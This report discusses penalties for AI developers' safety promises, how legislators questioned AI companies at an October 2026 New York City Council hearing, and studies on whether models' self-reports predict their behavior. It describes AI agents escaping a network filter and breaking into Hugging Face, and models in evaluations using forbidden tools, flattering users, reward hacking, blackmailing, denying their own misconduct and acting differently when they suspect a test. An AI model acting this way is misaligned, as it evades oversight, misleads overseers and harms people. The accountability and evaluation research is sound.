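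| RAISE Act, from January 2027 | State, through standing requirements | Similar, plus ownership and contact details | Office in the Department of Financial Services; attorney general | $1 million, then $3 million per violation |
| EU AI Act, fines since August 2026 | European Commission | Documents and information it requests | European Commission | 3% of turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
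| California unfair competition law, in force | Attorney general, by subpoena | Investigators' questions; public claims must not mislead | Courts | $2,500 per violation, plus court orders |
| FTC Act, in force | FTC, by legal demand | Investigators' questions; claims to consumers must not mislead | FTC and courts | Over $50,000 per violation of an order |
| Securities law, in force | Investors and the SEC | Facts that matter to investors | SEC, investors and courts | $25 million criminal fine for a company, plus damages |
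| Contract | Customer | Whatever the parties agree | Anyone the parties name | Agreed sum, within limits set by courts |

### Would developers simply promise less?

The main objection to these penalties is that they discourage developers from making firm promises. Under SB 53, a developer that publishes a demanding framework has more ways to break the law than a developer that publishes a weak one. Its lawyers therefore have a reason to replace "we will delay the release" with "we may consider delaying the release", which is much harder to violate.

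Developers can also keep their more ambitious promises out of the documents the law covers. Anthropic announced in December 2025 that it would use a separate framework to comply with SB 53 and keep its Responsible Scaling Policy, which contained the pledge to pause, as a voluntary policy. Anthropic may have had good reasons for separating the two, but a regulator that wants to enforce a promise needs to know which document contains it.

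Penalties should discourage some promises. If a hasty developer stops promising to delay because it fears a fine, the regulator learns more from the promises that remain. But penalties do harm when careful developers withdraw useful promises because they might break them by accident. Suppose a developer has a 5% chance of missing each promised test by mistake, and a regulator then has a 20% chance of finding out and imposing the maximum fine. With a $600 million fine, each promise has an expected cost of $6 million, so the developer might well promise a few less tests. With a $1 million fine, the expected cost is only $10,000. A penalty too small to deter lying is therefore also unlikely to deter developers from making promises, unless they worry about the lawsuit or the publicity.

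Legislators can respond by requiring minimum content. If every developer must state which test would stop a release, none can avoid the risk by saying nothing. SB 53 and the RAISE Act partly do this by listing ten subjects that every framework must cover. But SB 53 only requires a developer to describe how it "approaches" each subject, so a framework could cover all ten and still commit the company to very little. The RAISE Act requires a description "in detail", which helps only if New York's new office rejects vague ones.

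The earlier New York bill had a better test, requiring developers to write safety protocols specific enough that an outsider could readily establish whether they had followed them. A regulator could go further and provide a form for developers to state the name of the test, the result that would stop a release, who would make the decision, and how much notice the company would give before changing any of these. A developer could still choose a very permissive threshold, but the regulator could compare it with other developers' thresholds.

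Kartik extended his model to let the sender be vague or silent without penalty. When the two sides' interests conflict strongly and the penalty for lying is high enough to deter it, the sender reveals everything, as in unravelling. But if the regulator accepts "we may consider delaying" as if it were a promise, a penalty for false statements will mostly lead developers to write vaguer ones.

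## Questioning a developer before a release: a worked example

A regulator can use its own form to require a company to name the test and the person who decides, but a legislator at a hearing has to ask for these details, usually from a witness with prepared answers. At the New York City Council's hearing on 5 October 2026, Speaker Julie Menin asked for a firm promise and didn't get one, partly because of how she worded the question.

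### What the companies answered

Menin asked the four companies to commit under oath to holding back any model that failed an internal test or an evaluation by outsiders the company had not chosen. According to ABC Color, OpenAI's Morgan Dwyer replied that the company would not release models it did not consider safe. She added that outside parties and the US and British governments helped with its evaluations, and that OpenAI had delayed releases to strengthen safeguards and would do so again if necessary.

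Menin asked what OpenAI would do if a model failed a safety test or an outsider judged it unsafe. Dwyer promised only that OpenAI would act on its own opinion of whether a model was unsafe. In the categories that Farganis and Wedeking used for Supreme Court nominees, this is closest to a non-answer, because Dwyer neither promised to act in the cases Menin described nor openly refused to. A generous scorer might call the answer qualified, since OpenAI would presumably consider some models that failed a test to be unsafe.

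The other replies are harder to classify, because Menin also asked the panel to quantify the risk of a worst-case catastrophe. ABC Color reports that Meta's witness, asked to quantify risk, said he did not want to be imprecise. The report does not make clear which request he was answering when he described Meta's safety system, or which the witnesses from Anthropic and Google were answering. The table classifies each company's replies both ways.

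| Company | Reported reply | As an answer about the promise | As an answer about the size of the risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Would not release models it considered unsafe; said "I don't know" when asked for a figure | Non-answer | Refused |
| Anthropic | Has worked for four years on measuring risks, and publishes its view of how likely some of them are | Non-answer | Qualified |
| Meta | Has several layers of safety measures; did not want to give an imprecise figure | Non-answer | Refused, with a reason |
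| Google | Uses frameworks to detect dangerous capabilities; science cannot yet support precise probabilities | Non-answer | Refused, with a reason |

None of the replies was fully forthcoming on either question. Press reports quote only parts of the replies, so the full record could change some of these classifications. BetaNYC's *NYC Council hearing transcripts* includes all 830 speaking turns from the hearing, with video for checking quotations.

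KSAT reports that Menin called Dwyer's reply about the size of the risk "flippant at best". Farganis and Wedeking would have coded "I don't know" as not forthcoming, but that seems harsh here, because probably nobody knows the figure. Ya Libnan's *AI researcher warns ‘we are racing to build and grow our own* (2026) quotes Menin concluding that none of the four companies could quantify the risk, which she found "troubling at best". That may well be troubling, but a careful company and a hasty one would both lack the number, so asking for it could not distinguish them.

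More usefully, Dwyer also told the Council that companies should not train a model unless they can make an extremely strong case that they can keep it under human control. Two weeks earlier, OpenAI had stopped a training run after an agent got past a network filter. A questioner could then ask whether OpenAI had made that case before the run began, who judged it, and where the company recorded it.

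One company, SpaceX, which owns the developer of the Grok models, responded to a subpoena by saying that it wanted to work with the city but would not attend the hearing, according to CBS News' *New York City Council holds landmark AI oversight hearing*. The city went to court over the refusal. The Council can learn little from SpaceX's absence about how the company tests its models, but the absence suggests how readily the company would answer the next set of questions.

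### Rewriting the question

Even a careful company would have trouble saying yes to Menin's question. Developers run many tests, and a model can fail one that has little to do with safety. A company that promised to hold back a model after any failed internal test would also have a reason to run fewer tests, or easier ones. An honest witness would therefore hesitate. An immediate yes might even have been a slightly bad sign, since a company that didn't intend to keep the promise could easily give one.

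The question also combined two requests of very different value. All four companies had already promised at the 2024 Seoul summit to hold back models that exceeded risk thresholds the companies set themselves, as ITPro reported at the time. Menin's request went further only in asking them to accept the judgement of outsiders they had not chosen. OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta all said at the hearing that they supported outside evaluators, according to Dugan's *NYC Lawmakers Grill AI Executives and Former Employees as City Weighs Guardrails*. That support does not commit them to letting others choose the evaluators or to acting on the findings.

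In a better version, the questioner would ask only about the outside evaluation and settle its terms one at a time. The example in the table is a test of whether a model attacks computer systems outside its assigned task, as OpenAI's agents did when they broke into Hugging Face.

| Detail to add | Possible wording | What a company could do without it and still keep its word |
|---|---|---|
| Test | "An evaluator chosen by the Council will run its containment test" | Pick an easy test |
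| Failing result | "The model fails if it attacks any system outside its task in 300 runs" | Call a poor result a partial success |
| Action | "You will give nobody outside the company access, and use the model internally only to repair it" | Release it to selected customers |
| Deadline | "The evaluator will have the final version at least 30 days before release" | Hand it over too late for a proper test |
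| Who decides | "The evaluator decides whether the model has failed" | Overrule the evaluator |
| Exceptions | "Only the board may grant an exception, and it will publish its reasons within a day" | Make an exception quietly |
| Changes | "You will announce any change to this promise 30 days before it takes effect" | Withdraw the promise just before the release |

The question should state the number of runs because a short test can miss a serious fault. A model that attacks an outside system in 5% of runs has a 36% chance of getting through 20 runs without doing so, but almost no chance of getting through 300. If the model passes all 300, the evaluator can be fairly confident that the true rate is below about 1%. However, under the strict limit, a model that misbehaves only once in 1,000 runs would fail about a quarter of the time, so a careful developer might reasonably ask for a second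 test after a single failure.

The 30-day deadline comes from the industry. Demis Hassabis, the co-founder of Google DeepMind, proposed a standards body that would review frontier models before release, and the chief executives of Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI endorsed the plan, according to TechCentral's *The plan to stop AI from breaking the world*. Witnesses from Google and OpenAI would therefore struggle to call a month unworkable. The question should say "at least" 30 days, because Hassabis wrote that companies would share their models "up to 30 days before release", which a company could satisfy by sharing a model the day before.

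A question that covers only the public release leaves out the company's own use of the model, which can continue while the release is held back. An Anthropic spokesperson acknowledged to Axios that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe", as quoted in IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn Unreleased Models Are Too*. Developers also use new models to help build the next ones. Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026) reports that on 30 November Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, suggested that Congress consider a pause of 60 to 90 days before a company may use a new model this way.

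These details make a broken promise easy to see, which gives a company that expects to break it a reason to refuse or to bargain over the terms. A dishonest company can still say yes, however, and it loses nothing by doing so if breaking the promise has no consequences. The questioner can give such a company more reason to refuse by asking for something it must do now, such as signing a contract with the evaluator. The Council could also take the decision away from the company. The Business Times' *Ex-Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon testifies at New York City Council AI hearing* describes a proposal to require third-party validation of some AI systems before anyone deploys them in the city.

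### The finished list

The companies' own documents supply some of the terms. An early edition of METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* found that the policies it covered set conditions for halting development and said when evaluations would take place, typically during training and both before and after deployment. A questioner should read the company's framework first and spend the hearing on what it leaves open. These ten questions would suit most developers that are preparing to release a model:

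1. When did a test result last make you delay, restrict or cancel a release? What was the test, what was the result, and how long did the delay last?
2. Which document, written at the time, records that decision? Will you show it to us or to an inspector?
3. Which tests must your next model pass before release? For each one, what result counts as a failure, how many runs will you do, and on which version of the model?
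4. Will you give the final version to an evaluator that we choose, at least 30 days before release? May the evaluator publish its findings without your approval?
5. If the model fails one of these tests, will you withhold it from everyone outside the company until a corrected version passes? What will you use it for internally in the meantime?
6. Who decides whether the model has failed, and who can overrule that decision?
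7. Who may grant an exception, on what grounds, and when will you publish it?
8. How many days before changing any of these commitments will you announce the change, and where?
9. What will you do if a competitor releases a comparable model while you are holding yours back?
10. Will the person who makes the release decision confirm these answers in writing during the week before release?

The list starts with past delays because a real delay leaves records the company can show. A company that answers "never" may have been careless, or its models may have passed every test that mattered. The questioner can then ask when the company came closest to delaying a release and why it went ahead.

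Question 9 is about the reason Anthropic gave for dropping its pledge to pause. Amodei has since argued that only a law can make every company comply, so a company might sincerely support a rule and still refuse to follow it alone. A questioner can test this by asking, "Would you agree if the other companies here agreed too?" A company whose only objection is competition should say yes. If all four rivals at the hearing said yes, each company's condition would be met. The companies might want legal advice before agreeing to delay products together, and SpaceX's absence would give them a fair reason to hesitate.

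Jumaane Williams, New York City's public advocate, instead asked the companies at the hearing which guardrail they would resist hardest, and why, according to a press release from his office (NYC Public Advocate, 2026). This is a better question than most because no company can answer it with a general assurance about safety. But it implies, as the press release explains, that lawmakers should pursue whatever guardrail the companies name. A company that understood this would name one that it didn't much mind, or one that could never become law. Williams might have learned more by picking two of the ten bills before the Council and asking which would do more to prevent an accident, although a company would still have a reason to favour the cheaper one.

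### Asking people separately

The four witnesses testified as a panel, so each could hear how the others dealt with difficult questions. Three worked in policy. The fourth, Anthropic's Logan Graham, leads the team that tests the company's models for dangerous capabilities. No company sent both someone who helps decide on releases and someone who runs the tests.

A questioner could ask an executive and the head of testing the same ten questions separately, before either has seen the other's answers. If the executive says a failed test delayed the last release by three weeks, the head of testing should remember the test. If the head of testing has never heard of the person who supposedly decides whether a model has failed, the developer may not be following its written procedure.

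Agreement is most convincing on details that the two had no reason to rehearse, such as who called the meeting or which result arrived last. Suppose a questioner asks about three such details, each with four equally plausible answers. Two people inventing their answers separately would agree on all three only 1 time in 64. If two truthful people agree on each detail 90% of the time, they would agree on all three about 73% of the time, so full agreement would have a likelihood ratio of about 47. But if the two had prepared the story together, they would agree about as often as truthful people, or more often, and the ratio would be close to 1 or below it. Disagreement doesn't prove lying, since 27% of truthful pairs would also differ on at least one detail.

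Staff may be more candid than executives, but they can be fired for speaking. Dugan reports that OpenAI had fired researchers for allegedly sharing information about rogue agents. Dwyer told the Council that she had not been involved in the firings and didn't know whether that was the reason, and that OpenAI has strong policies against retaliation. She may well have been telling the truth, but her lack of knowledge is a good reason to call a witness who was involved.

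Outside evaluators can collect answers from staff confidentially, though the company may control whether those answers are published. According to thezvi, Apollo Research's agreement with OpenAI bars it from publishing what employees say unless OpenAI formally attests to the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to attest, Apollo may disclose the refusal and explain how it limits Apollo's conclusions. If OpenAI disputes an employee's account, the public might therefore learn only that some information is missing.

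Differences between staff and management had become public by late November. Axios reported, drawing on more than two dozen sources, that staff at Anthropic and OpenAI considered some unreleased models too dangerous to release, according to IBTimes UK. OpenAI's spokesperson said the company had adopted new safety requirements that could slow releases, and Anthropic's said it might hold back even if doing so hurt the company. Both sides could be right, because staff were describing the models and the spokespeople were describing what the companies might do about them. People who contact a reporter are also likely to be more worried than their colleagues. Amodei later confirmed part of the reporting, saying Anthropic had pushed back its release schedule and delayed the start of training for its next model by six weeks, according to Ya Libnan.

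A single respondent can also contradict himself if asked enough questions. In *Complex Questionnaires* (2014), Jacob Glazer and Ariel Rubinstein model a questioner who wants to grant a request only to people with certain characteristics, and who commits in advance to accepting certain combinations of answers. A dishonest respondent looks for a combination that will succeed, but can detect only some of the patterns connecting the acceptable answers. Glazer and Rubinstein proved that a sufficiently complex questionnaire can treat truthful respondents correctly while leaving dishonest ones almost no chance of success.

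Suppose a questionnaire has ten yes-or-no questions about how a company handled a failed test. There are 1,024 possible sets of answers, but real events could produce only 32 of them. For example, a company can't have retested a corrected model if it never corrected one. Someone answering at random would give one of those 32 sets about 3% of the time. Someone who noticed three connections between the answers, each ruling out half of the remaining sets but none of the 32, and guessed among the rest would succeed 25% of the time. A truthful respondent can give one of the 32 by describing what happened, without noticing any of these connections.

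A large AI company is much harder to catch in a contradiction than the respondent in this model, because it has lawyers, plenty of time and software that can check its story for inconsistencies. The method should work better for unexpected follow-up questions at a hearing than for a list sent weeks ahead. It works only for claims about things that have already happened. A company that plans to break a promise doesn't have to invent past events, so its answers about the future can be consistent.

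### Scoring a set of replies

Raters should score candour separately from strength of commitment, because a company can answer a question fully and still promise nothing. In the invented example below, an answer scores 2 for candour if it is full, 1 if it is partial, and 0 if it is a non-answer or an unexplained refusal. It scores 2 for strength if it commits the company to something outsiders can check, 1 if the commitment has gaps, and 0 if it leaves the company free to do as it likes.

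| Question | Invented reply | Candour | Strength |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Past delay | "We held a model back for 19 days in April after it left its test network twice" | 2 | – |
| 2. Document | Will show part of the record to an inspector, because the rest describes a security flaw | 1 | – |
| 3. Tests | Names four tests but gives failing results for only three | 1 | 1 |
| 4. Evaluator | Accepts the Council's choice, the 30 days and free publication | 2 | 2 |
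| 5. Action | Will withhold the model and use it internally only to repair it | 2 | 2 |
| 6. Who decides | "Many teams contribute to our safety decisions" | 0 | 0 |
| 7. Exceptions | The chief executive may grant one for any reason and need not publish it | 2 | 0 |
| 8. Changes | Will announce them on its website 30 days ahead | 2 | 2 |
| 9. Competitor | "We always consider the wider landscape" | 0 | 0 |
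| 10. Confirmation | The head of policy will confirm the answers | 1 | 1 |

The company gets 13 out of 20 for candour and 8 out of 16 for strength. The total for strength is too generous, because questions 3 to 10 cover parts of a single promise. If the chief executive can grant an exception for any reason, the company can accept the evaluator's finding that the model failed and release it anyway. The company's frank answer to question 7 therefore undermines its answers to questions 4 and 5. A questioner with time for one follow-up should ask the company to publish every exception before the release.

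To turn the replies into a probability, the questioner has to judge how much more often a company that will keep its promise would give them. Suppose the questioner initially sees a 50% chance that the company will keep it, and judges that such a company is three times as likely to accept the outside evaluator and twice as likely to have a record of the April delay. If the two pieces of evidence are independent, the ratios multiply:

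1 × 3 × 2 = 6

Odds of 6 to 1 are a probability of about 86%. Suppose that instead of producing the April record, the company sends another spokesperson, who repeats the promise from the same briefing note. That reply might have had a ratio of 2 if the questioner had heard it on its own, but after the original promise it adds no evidence, so the odds stay at 3 to 1, a probability of 75%.

Most answers fall between these cases. A ratio of 2 for the April record could mean that 80% of companies that will keep their promise have such a record, compared with 40% of those that will break it. But companies organised enough to agree to outside evaluation probably also keep better records. If, among companies that accept an evaluator, 64% of those that will break their promise have such a record, and the figure for those that will keep it stays at 80%, the ratio for the record falls to 1.25. The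 odds become 3.75 to 1, and the probability that the company will keep its promise is about 79%.

Ignoring the evasive replies would make the questioner too confident that the company will keep its promise. Suppose that 40% of companies that will keep the promise would dodge questions 6 and 9, compared with 60% of those that will break it. If these replies are independent of the rest, they multiply the odds that the company will keep its promise by two thirds. The odds fall from 6 to 1 to 4 to 1, and the probability falls from 86% to 80%.

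The ratios are judgements, since there are too few developers to measure them. A questioner should write the ratios down before hearing the replies, then check whether reasonable changes to them would alter the decision. All of these results would be high enough if the questioner needed 70% confidence to approve a release, but at 85% it would matter a great deal whether the April record was independent evidence.

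### Hearings and letters compared

The House of Commons committee, which scheduled its hearing for 13 October, got clearer answers than Menin did on one point. The companies' representatives said how they would respond if Britain's intelligence agencies or its AI Security Institute warned that a model was dangerous. OpenAI's Tom Duff Gordon said his company would check the warning immediately and give it the highest priority, TVN24 reports.

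Both companies qualified their answers about stopping a model in informative ways. In TVN24's Polish translation, Duff Gordon said only that OpenAI could halt a model it controlled, while Anthropic's Lord Booth Smith said his company would withdraw one on convincing evidence. That leaves open who decides what is convincing. Both men also added a caveat about models hosted by other firms, which a general promise about safety would have hidden. The committee could then ask which hosting contracts let the developer switch a model off, and how quickly.

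US senator Josh Hawley instead sent OpenAI 16 written questions after its agents broke into Hugging Face. Numbered questions have an advantage over a hearing because anyone can see which ones the company has skipped. The company also has time to look up a date or a test result, so it can't use a witness's ignorance as an excuse. It can attach documents, and the person who makes the decisions can sign the reply.

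A letter also gives lawyers and communications staff time to prepare all the answers together, which makes the answers less independent of one another. The questioner can't interrupt to ask whether the company is declining to answer. If the questions aren't precise, the written answers can be as uninformative as a speech. Before the New York hearing, according to CBS News, an OpenAI executive wrote to the Council that the company tests its models for dangerous capabilities, strengthens security and monitors for failures of its safeguards. Meta said that safety is "core to everything we do". OpenAI at least named activities that someone could look into, but neither company gave a result or a date in these statements.

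Hearings leave very little time to establish facts. The New York hearing lasted just over ten hours and had 106 speakers, an average of less than six minutes each. The Council could have sent the ten questions to each company two weeks earlier, asked for documents with the reply, and published the answers side by side. Menin could then have used her time with each witness to ask the questions that the company had left blank.

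## Asking the AI system what it would do

Anyone with access to a model can also question it directly. Researchers can ask it the same question thousands of times, then put it in the situation they described and record what it does. This lets them measure how well its answers predict its conduct, which nobody can do with much precision for the few companies that build the models.

Blandfort and Pawar (2026), in *Strangers to Themselves*, made this comparison for nine models from six developers. They tested three of the strongest (Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro) both with and without step-by-step reasoning, which gave twelve entries in all. Nine evaluations measured how often a model:

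- favoured some demographic groups in decisions about loans, jobs or parole;
- used a forbidden tool under pressure;
- answered exam questions correctly;
- dropped a correct answer when a user disagreed, which researchers call sycophancy;
- picked an exam answer it believed wrong because that answer earned more points, a form of reward hacking;
- broke an airline's rules for an insistent customer;
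- passed such a customer to a human agent;
- lied under pressure about something it had accepted as true when asked neutrally;
- resorted to blackmail, leaked secrets or let someone die when its goals were under threat.

Each evaluation covers many conditions, such as different exam subjects. Blandfort and Pawar measured how often each model showed the behavior in every condition and tried to predict those rates with fifteen methods. They scored each method by the correlation between predicted and measured rates, averaged over models and evaluations. A high score means that the method identified the conditions where a behavior was more common, even if it got the overall level wrong. They left out cases in which the measured behavior was too noisy or too constant to predict. They wrote down their main claims before scoring the final set of conditions, and most of those claims held.

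### The sycophancy test

In the sycophancy test, a model answers multiple-choice questions from MMLU, an exam that covers 57 subjects. When the model gets one right, the user insists that a different option is correct. The model's sycophancy rate for a subject is the share of its correct answers that it then abandons.

Self-reports can fail, as they did with Meta's Llama-3.3-70B. Given a description of the situation and asked how many times out of 100 it would change its answer after a user objected, it replied 0 for every subject. Its replies therefore could not be used to tell which subjects it was more likely to give in on. When it was shown the exact questions and the user's objections, its predictions correlated with its measured rates at 0.20. The other models' average rate of giving in correlated more strongly with Llama's rates, at 0.37, and could be calculated without asking Llama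 anything.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that Llama gives in 10% of the time in history and 40% in law. Llama answered 0% for both, so an evaluator who relied on its answers would see no reason to test law more heavily. If the other models averaged 15% in history and 35% in law, the evaluator would have a reason to do so.

### Is the answer about this model?

The table shows the main results across all the evaluations. The last column converts each correlation into roughly the chance of correctly picking which of two situations has the higher rate, using the same bell-curve assumption as the job applicant example.

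| Who or what makes the prediction | Correlation with measured behavior | Chance of ranking two situations correctly |
|---|---|---|
| The model, about itself, from a description | 0.04 | 51% |
| The model, about AI agents in general, from a description | 0.16 | 55% |
| The model, choosing which of two situations is likelier to lead it to act | 0.22 | 57% |
| The model, about itself, after seeing its own record in other conditions | 0.19 | 56% |
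| A different model, after seeing the same record | 0.28 | 59% |
| The model, about itself, after seeing the exact test items | 0.24 | 58% |
| The model, about AI agents in general, after seeing the exact items | 0.28 | 59% |
| Other models, each about itself, after seeing the exact items | 0.35 | 61% |
| Other models' measured behavior | 0.53 | 68% |

A correlation of 0.24 might arise because the model has some information about itself, or because it has information about how AI systems usually behave and is fairly typical. Blandfort and Pawar used several controls to separate these explanations.

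One control uses the same information but replaces "you" in the question with "capable AI agents in general". If the model's predictions drew on special information about itself, this change should make them worse. They didn't get worse, although the difference between 0.28 and 0.24 is too small to show that the general question is better.

Another control predicts the target model's behavior from other models' answers about themselves. These answers did significantly better than the target's own, perhaps partly because averaging several answers removes some of the error. A fairer comparison checks one model's answers against every model's behavior. A model's answers correlated at 0.27 with its own behavior and at 0.25 with that of the other models, so they reveal little about that model in particular.

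Claude Sonnet 4, which was not among the models tested, also made better use of each model's record than the model itself did. It read the model's measured rates in some conditions and predicted the rates in the others more accurately. The useful information was in that record, which an evaluator can read without questioning the model.

These failures would mean little if all models behaved alike, because there would be nothing distinctive to know. Blandfort and Pawar therefore estimated how much of the measurable variation in a model's behavior belongs to that model:

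model-specific share = 1 − (*r* ÷ *c*)²

Here *r* is the correlation between the model's rates and the other models' average, and *c* is the highest correlation possible given the measurement noise. If *r* is 0.6 and *c* is 0.9, the share is about 0.56. The estimated share was about 0.97 for breaking the airline's rules but only about 0.04 for exam accuracy, because models tend to do badly on the same subjects.

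Self-knowledge would help most on the airline test, because the other models' behavior was no guide there (−0.09). But self-reports were no guide either (0.01), and seeing the test items raised the figure only to 0.11. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because each model ranked only seven conditions and saw only the start of what could be a long conversation. A person might also struggle to predict the fortieth step of a negotiation.

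The models' answers may still have contained a little information specific to each model. After controlling for what the other models' behavior predicted, answers based on the exact items still correlated at 0.12 with the model's own behavior. Some of that correlation could come from reading the items carefully, which would help in predicting any model. The frontier models' self-reports were not detectably better than the smaller models', though the study was too small to rule out a modest improvement.

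### Why the answers flatter

Asking a model about itself changes the answer, usually in its favour. On the six evaluations where a high rate is harmful, models predicted a rate 15 percentage points lower for themselves than for AI agents in general. The difference fell to 9 points when they saw the exact items. On exam accuracy, where a high rate is good, models rated themselves 7 points higher. Blandfort and Pawar added this comparison after seeing the results, so it needs to be replicated, but the pattern is hard to explain as general caution about giving high numbers.

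The bias was strongest where an honest answer would sound worst. In the test with forbidden tools, every model gave the same denial in every condition, and the denials understated the measured rates by an average of 42 points. Models that often used the tools denied it just as models that rarely used them did, so a denial had a likelihood ratio of about 1, meaning it gave almost no evidence of which kind of model had made it.

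A more explicit question can make a model's prediction of its own behavior less accurate. One Gemini model's average prediction of its own reward-hacking rate fell from 75% to 0% when the test description spelled out that the behavior meant picking a wrong answer for points. The definition seems to have prompted a statement of the rule instead of an estimate of how often the model would break it.

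When a model wrongly predicts its own behavior, it could be concealing what it would do or be unable to predict it. To test for concealment, Blandfort and Pawar used a technique from surveys on sensitive subjects. They gave models lists of behaviors, only some of which included the sensitive one, and asked only how many of the behaviors they would engage in. The difference between the counts should reveal the sensitive behavior without a model having to admit to it. The resulting estimates did not correlate with what the models did. That suggests inability more than concealment, but the study could not fully separate the two.

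Asking about AI agents in general produced less biased answers on average than asking the system about itself, but the typical error was about the same (27 points, compared with 25 for "you"). The general question still understated the use of forbidden tools by 35 points. It also overstated reward hacking by 31 points, while self-reports understated it by only 2. Because the errors vary this much, adding 15 points to every answer would not remove the bias.

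### Training a model to know itself

A developer might try to solve the problem by training a model on its own record, as Blandfort and Pawar did with four models. They measured how much more often each model endorsed a behavior when endorsing it meant answering "yes" rather than "no". This tendency differs a good deal between models. They then trained each model to predict how often it would answer "yes" to various kinds of questions. All four became better at predicting their own tendency, even for kinds of questions they had not trained on.

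However, the training also changed the tendency by about 27 percentage points in Llama-3.3-70B and 5 in Gemma-4-31B. The same weights produce both a model's answers about itself and the behavior those answers describe, so changing one can change the other.

Suppose a model agrees with users 60% of the time, and its developer trains it to answer "60%" when asked how often it agrees. If the training lowers the rate to 45%, the answer describes the earlier model. The developer can measure the new rate and train the model to answer "45%", but that may move the rate to 50%. The answer becomes accurate only when another round of training no longer changes the behavior.

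Binder and colleagues, in *Looking inward* (2025), trained models to predict features of their next reply, such as its second word, and took the results as evidence of introspection. When Blandfort and Pawar repeated that training on Llama-3.3-70B, the improvement was narrow. The model's accuracy on these predictions rose from 46% to 74%, but the average correlation for its self-reports about how it tends to behave only went from 0.18 to 0.19. A developer who says its model can predict itself should be asked whether that means its next reply or its conduct across many situations.

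### Questionnaires

These experiments tested whether a model can predict the situations in which it will misbehave. A customer choosing between models may want to know something else, such as which one is most cautious, and could try giving each a personality questionnaire.

Contreras wrote 300 questionnaire items for *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026), covering habits that AI models are known for, including needless refusals and unwanted disclaimers. Earlier studies had used questionnaires written for people, so a poor result might have come from asking the wrong questions. Each of the 25 models answered every item 30 times. Their answers were very consistent and fell into five groups, which Contreras labelled responsiveness, deference, guardedness, boldness and verbosity.

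He then collected 2,500 replies to ordinary requests, and 151 people rated a sample of them on the same five traits. The average correlation between a model's description of itself and the human ratings was 0.09. The ratings were reliable enough to allow correlations of 0.55 to 0.78, so errors in them can't explain the low average. Verbosity had the highest correlation, 0.40, but with only 25 models even that could be chance.

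The result for guardedness is the most relevant to safety. People agreed fairly well on which models were guarded, but the models' own answers correlated with those ratings at −0.14. Claude Opus 4.6 described itself as much less guarded than the average model, while people rated it slightly more guarded than average.

Contreras also found that self-reports of responsiveness correlated at 0.53 with AI judges' ratings but only at 0.18 with people's ratings. A developer that relied on AI judges alone to check the self-reports would have wrongly concluded that the questionnaire worked.

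Researchers can also compare an AI system's questionnaire answers with the advice it gives. In *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs*, Taubenfeld, Gekhman and colleagues (2026) turned statements from psychological questionnaires into more than 2,200 dilemmas that a user might bring to a chatbot. In one, a flash sale on a trip to Iceland ends in five minutes and the user hasn't checked their savings or work schedule. All ten people asked would have waited, but Grok 4 recommended booking.

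To compare self-reports with advice, the researchers used only dilemmas on which people were divided, so that a model couldn't just follow an obvious social norm. All 25 models rated themselves in the lower half of a seven-point scale of impulsiveness, yet most recommended the impulsive option more than half the time. These two measures aren't directly comparable, since a 3 on the scale doesn't correspond to any particular share of dilemmas. The stronger evidence is that the self-ratings often failed to predict which models gave more impulsive advice. The researchers also told the models to choose one option, so the results may not apply to the hedged advice that users often get.

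### When stated preferences do predict behavior

Other studies have found much closer links. In *When Do LLM Preferences Predict Downstream Behavior?*, Slama, Souly and colleagues (2026) asked five frontier models which of 72 possible donation recipients they preferred. In separate conversations, they had the models advise a user on where to donate. The rankings from the two tasks correlated at 0.94 to 0.98. The models also refused more often to give advice about recipients they had ranked low.

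The link weakened when the models did a task instead of giving an opinion. Slama and colleagues told the models that correct answers to a reading test would earn money for a particular recipient. Two models did slightly better for recipients they preferred, one did slightly worse and two showed no clear difference. Even for the model with the clearest effect, accuracy varied by less than one percentage point. The recipient made no detectable difference on longer tasks that required software tools, but the researchers ran too few of these tasks to rule out a small effect. *Value Leakage* (2026) reports that models' persistence in a task of this kind did depend on who would receive the donation.

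Three other papers often cited on the positive side of this debate measured different things. *Utility Engineering* (Mazeika et al., 2025) argued that models' preferences are coherent, and more so in larger models. Such preferences could drive behavior, but their coherence doesn't establish that they do. *Will AI Tell Lies to Save Sick Children?* (Chiu et al., 2025) linked models' values to risky behavior on a separate benchmark, but it inferred those values from choices in dilemmas, so its result supports observing choices more than asking questions. *Brief explorations in LLM value rankings* (Hua et al., 2026) is more relevant to questioning because it compared models' stated preferences with their choices.

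Much of the disagreement comes from differences in how closely the question resembles the behavior. "Which charity do you prefer?" is nearly the same question as "Which charity should I give to?", and a model can answer both with a short opinion. Asking "Would you use a forbidden tool?" is much less like giving the model a long task in which the tool would help. Preferring one charity to another also isn't embarrassing, so the model is under less pressure to give a standard denial.

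The studies also differ in what they compare the answers with. Slama and colleagues showed that a model's preferences predict its own advice, but not that they do so better than another model's preferences would. That matters because *Do LLMs Have Desires?* reports coherent preferences in every model tested, and these were generally much alike. If five models would all recommend the same charities, asking any one of them would give a good forecast for the other four. This may be enough for a questioner who only wants a forecast, but an accurate forecast alone is not evidence that the model has insight into itself.

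Even a coherent preference may not motivate a model. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) reports a gap between models' measured preferences and their behavior, but notes that models might pursue their preferences in settings it did not test.

Some models avoid stating any preference. *Alignment Revisited* (2025) compared stated principles with choices in context for three models, but left Claude out of the main analysis because its answers to the basic questions were so neutral. A questioner would have to treat such neutral answers as non-answers and look at the model's choices instead.

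### Why an answer may not last until the release

Even a self-report that was accurate on the day of the interview could mislead someone deciding whether to release the model. Training can also favour reassuring answers whether or not they are true, even if the model has no motive to deceive. Developers train models to give answers that people rate highly, and "I would never do that" is usually an acceptable answer to a question about misconduct. Blandfort and Pawar point out that the usual training doesn't reward a model for keeping track of its own tendencies.

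A model may also notice that it is being tested and change both its answers and its behavior. Anthropic's system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5 (2025) reports that the model remarked on being tested in about 13% of conversations with an automated auditor. The card for Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) reports that Apollo Research saw high levels of such remarks in its early tests and concluded that it couldn't learn much about the model's alignment without substantial further experiments.

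Figures like the 13% count only the suspicions a model states, so they could miss cases where a model recognises the test and changes its behaviour without saying so. They also depend on how realistic the tests are. A lower figure for a newer model could mean that the developer wrote more realistic tests, or that the model mentions its suspicions less often.

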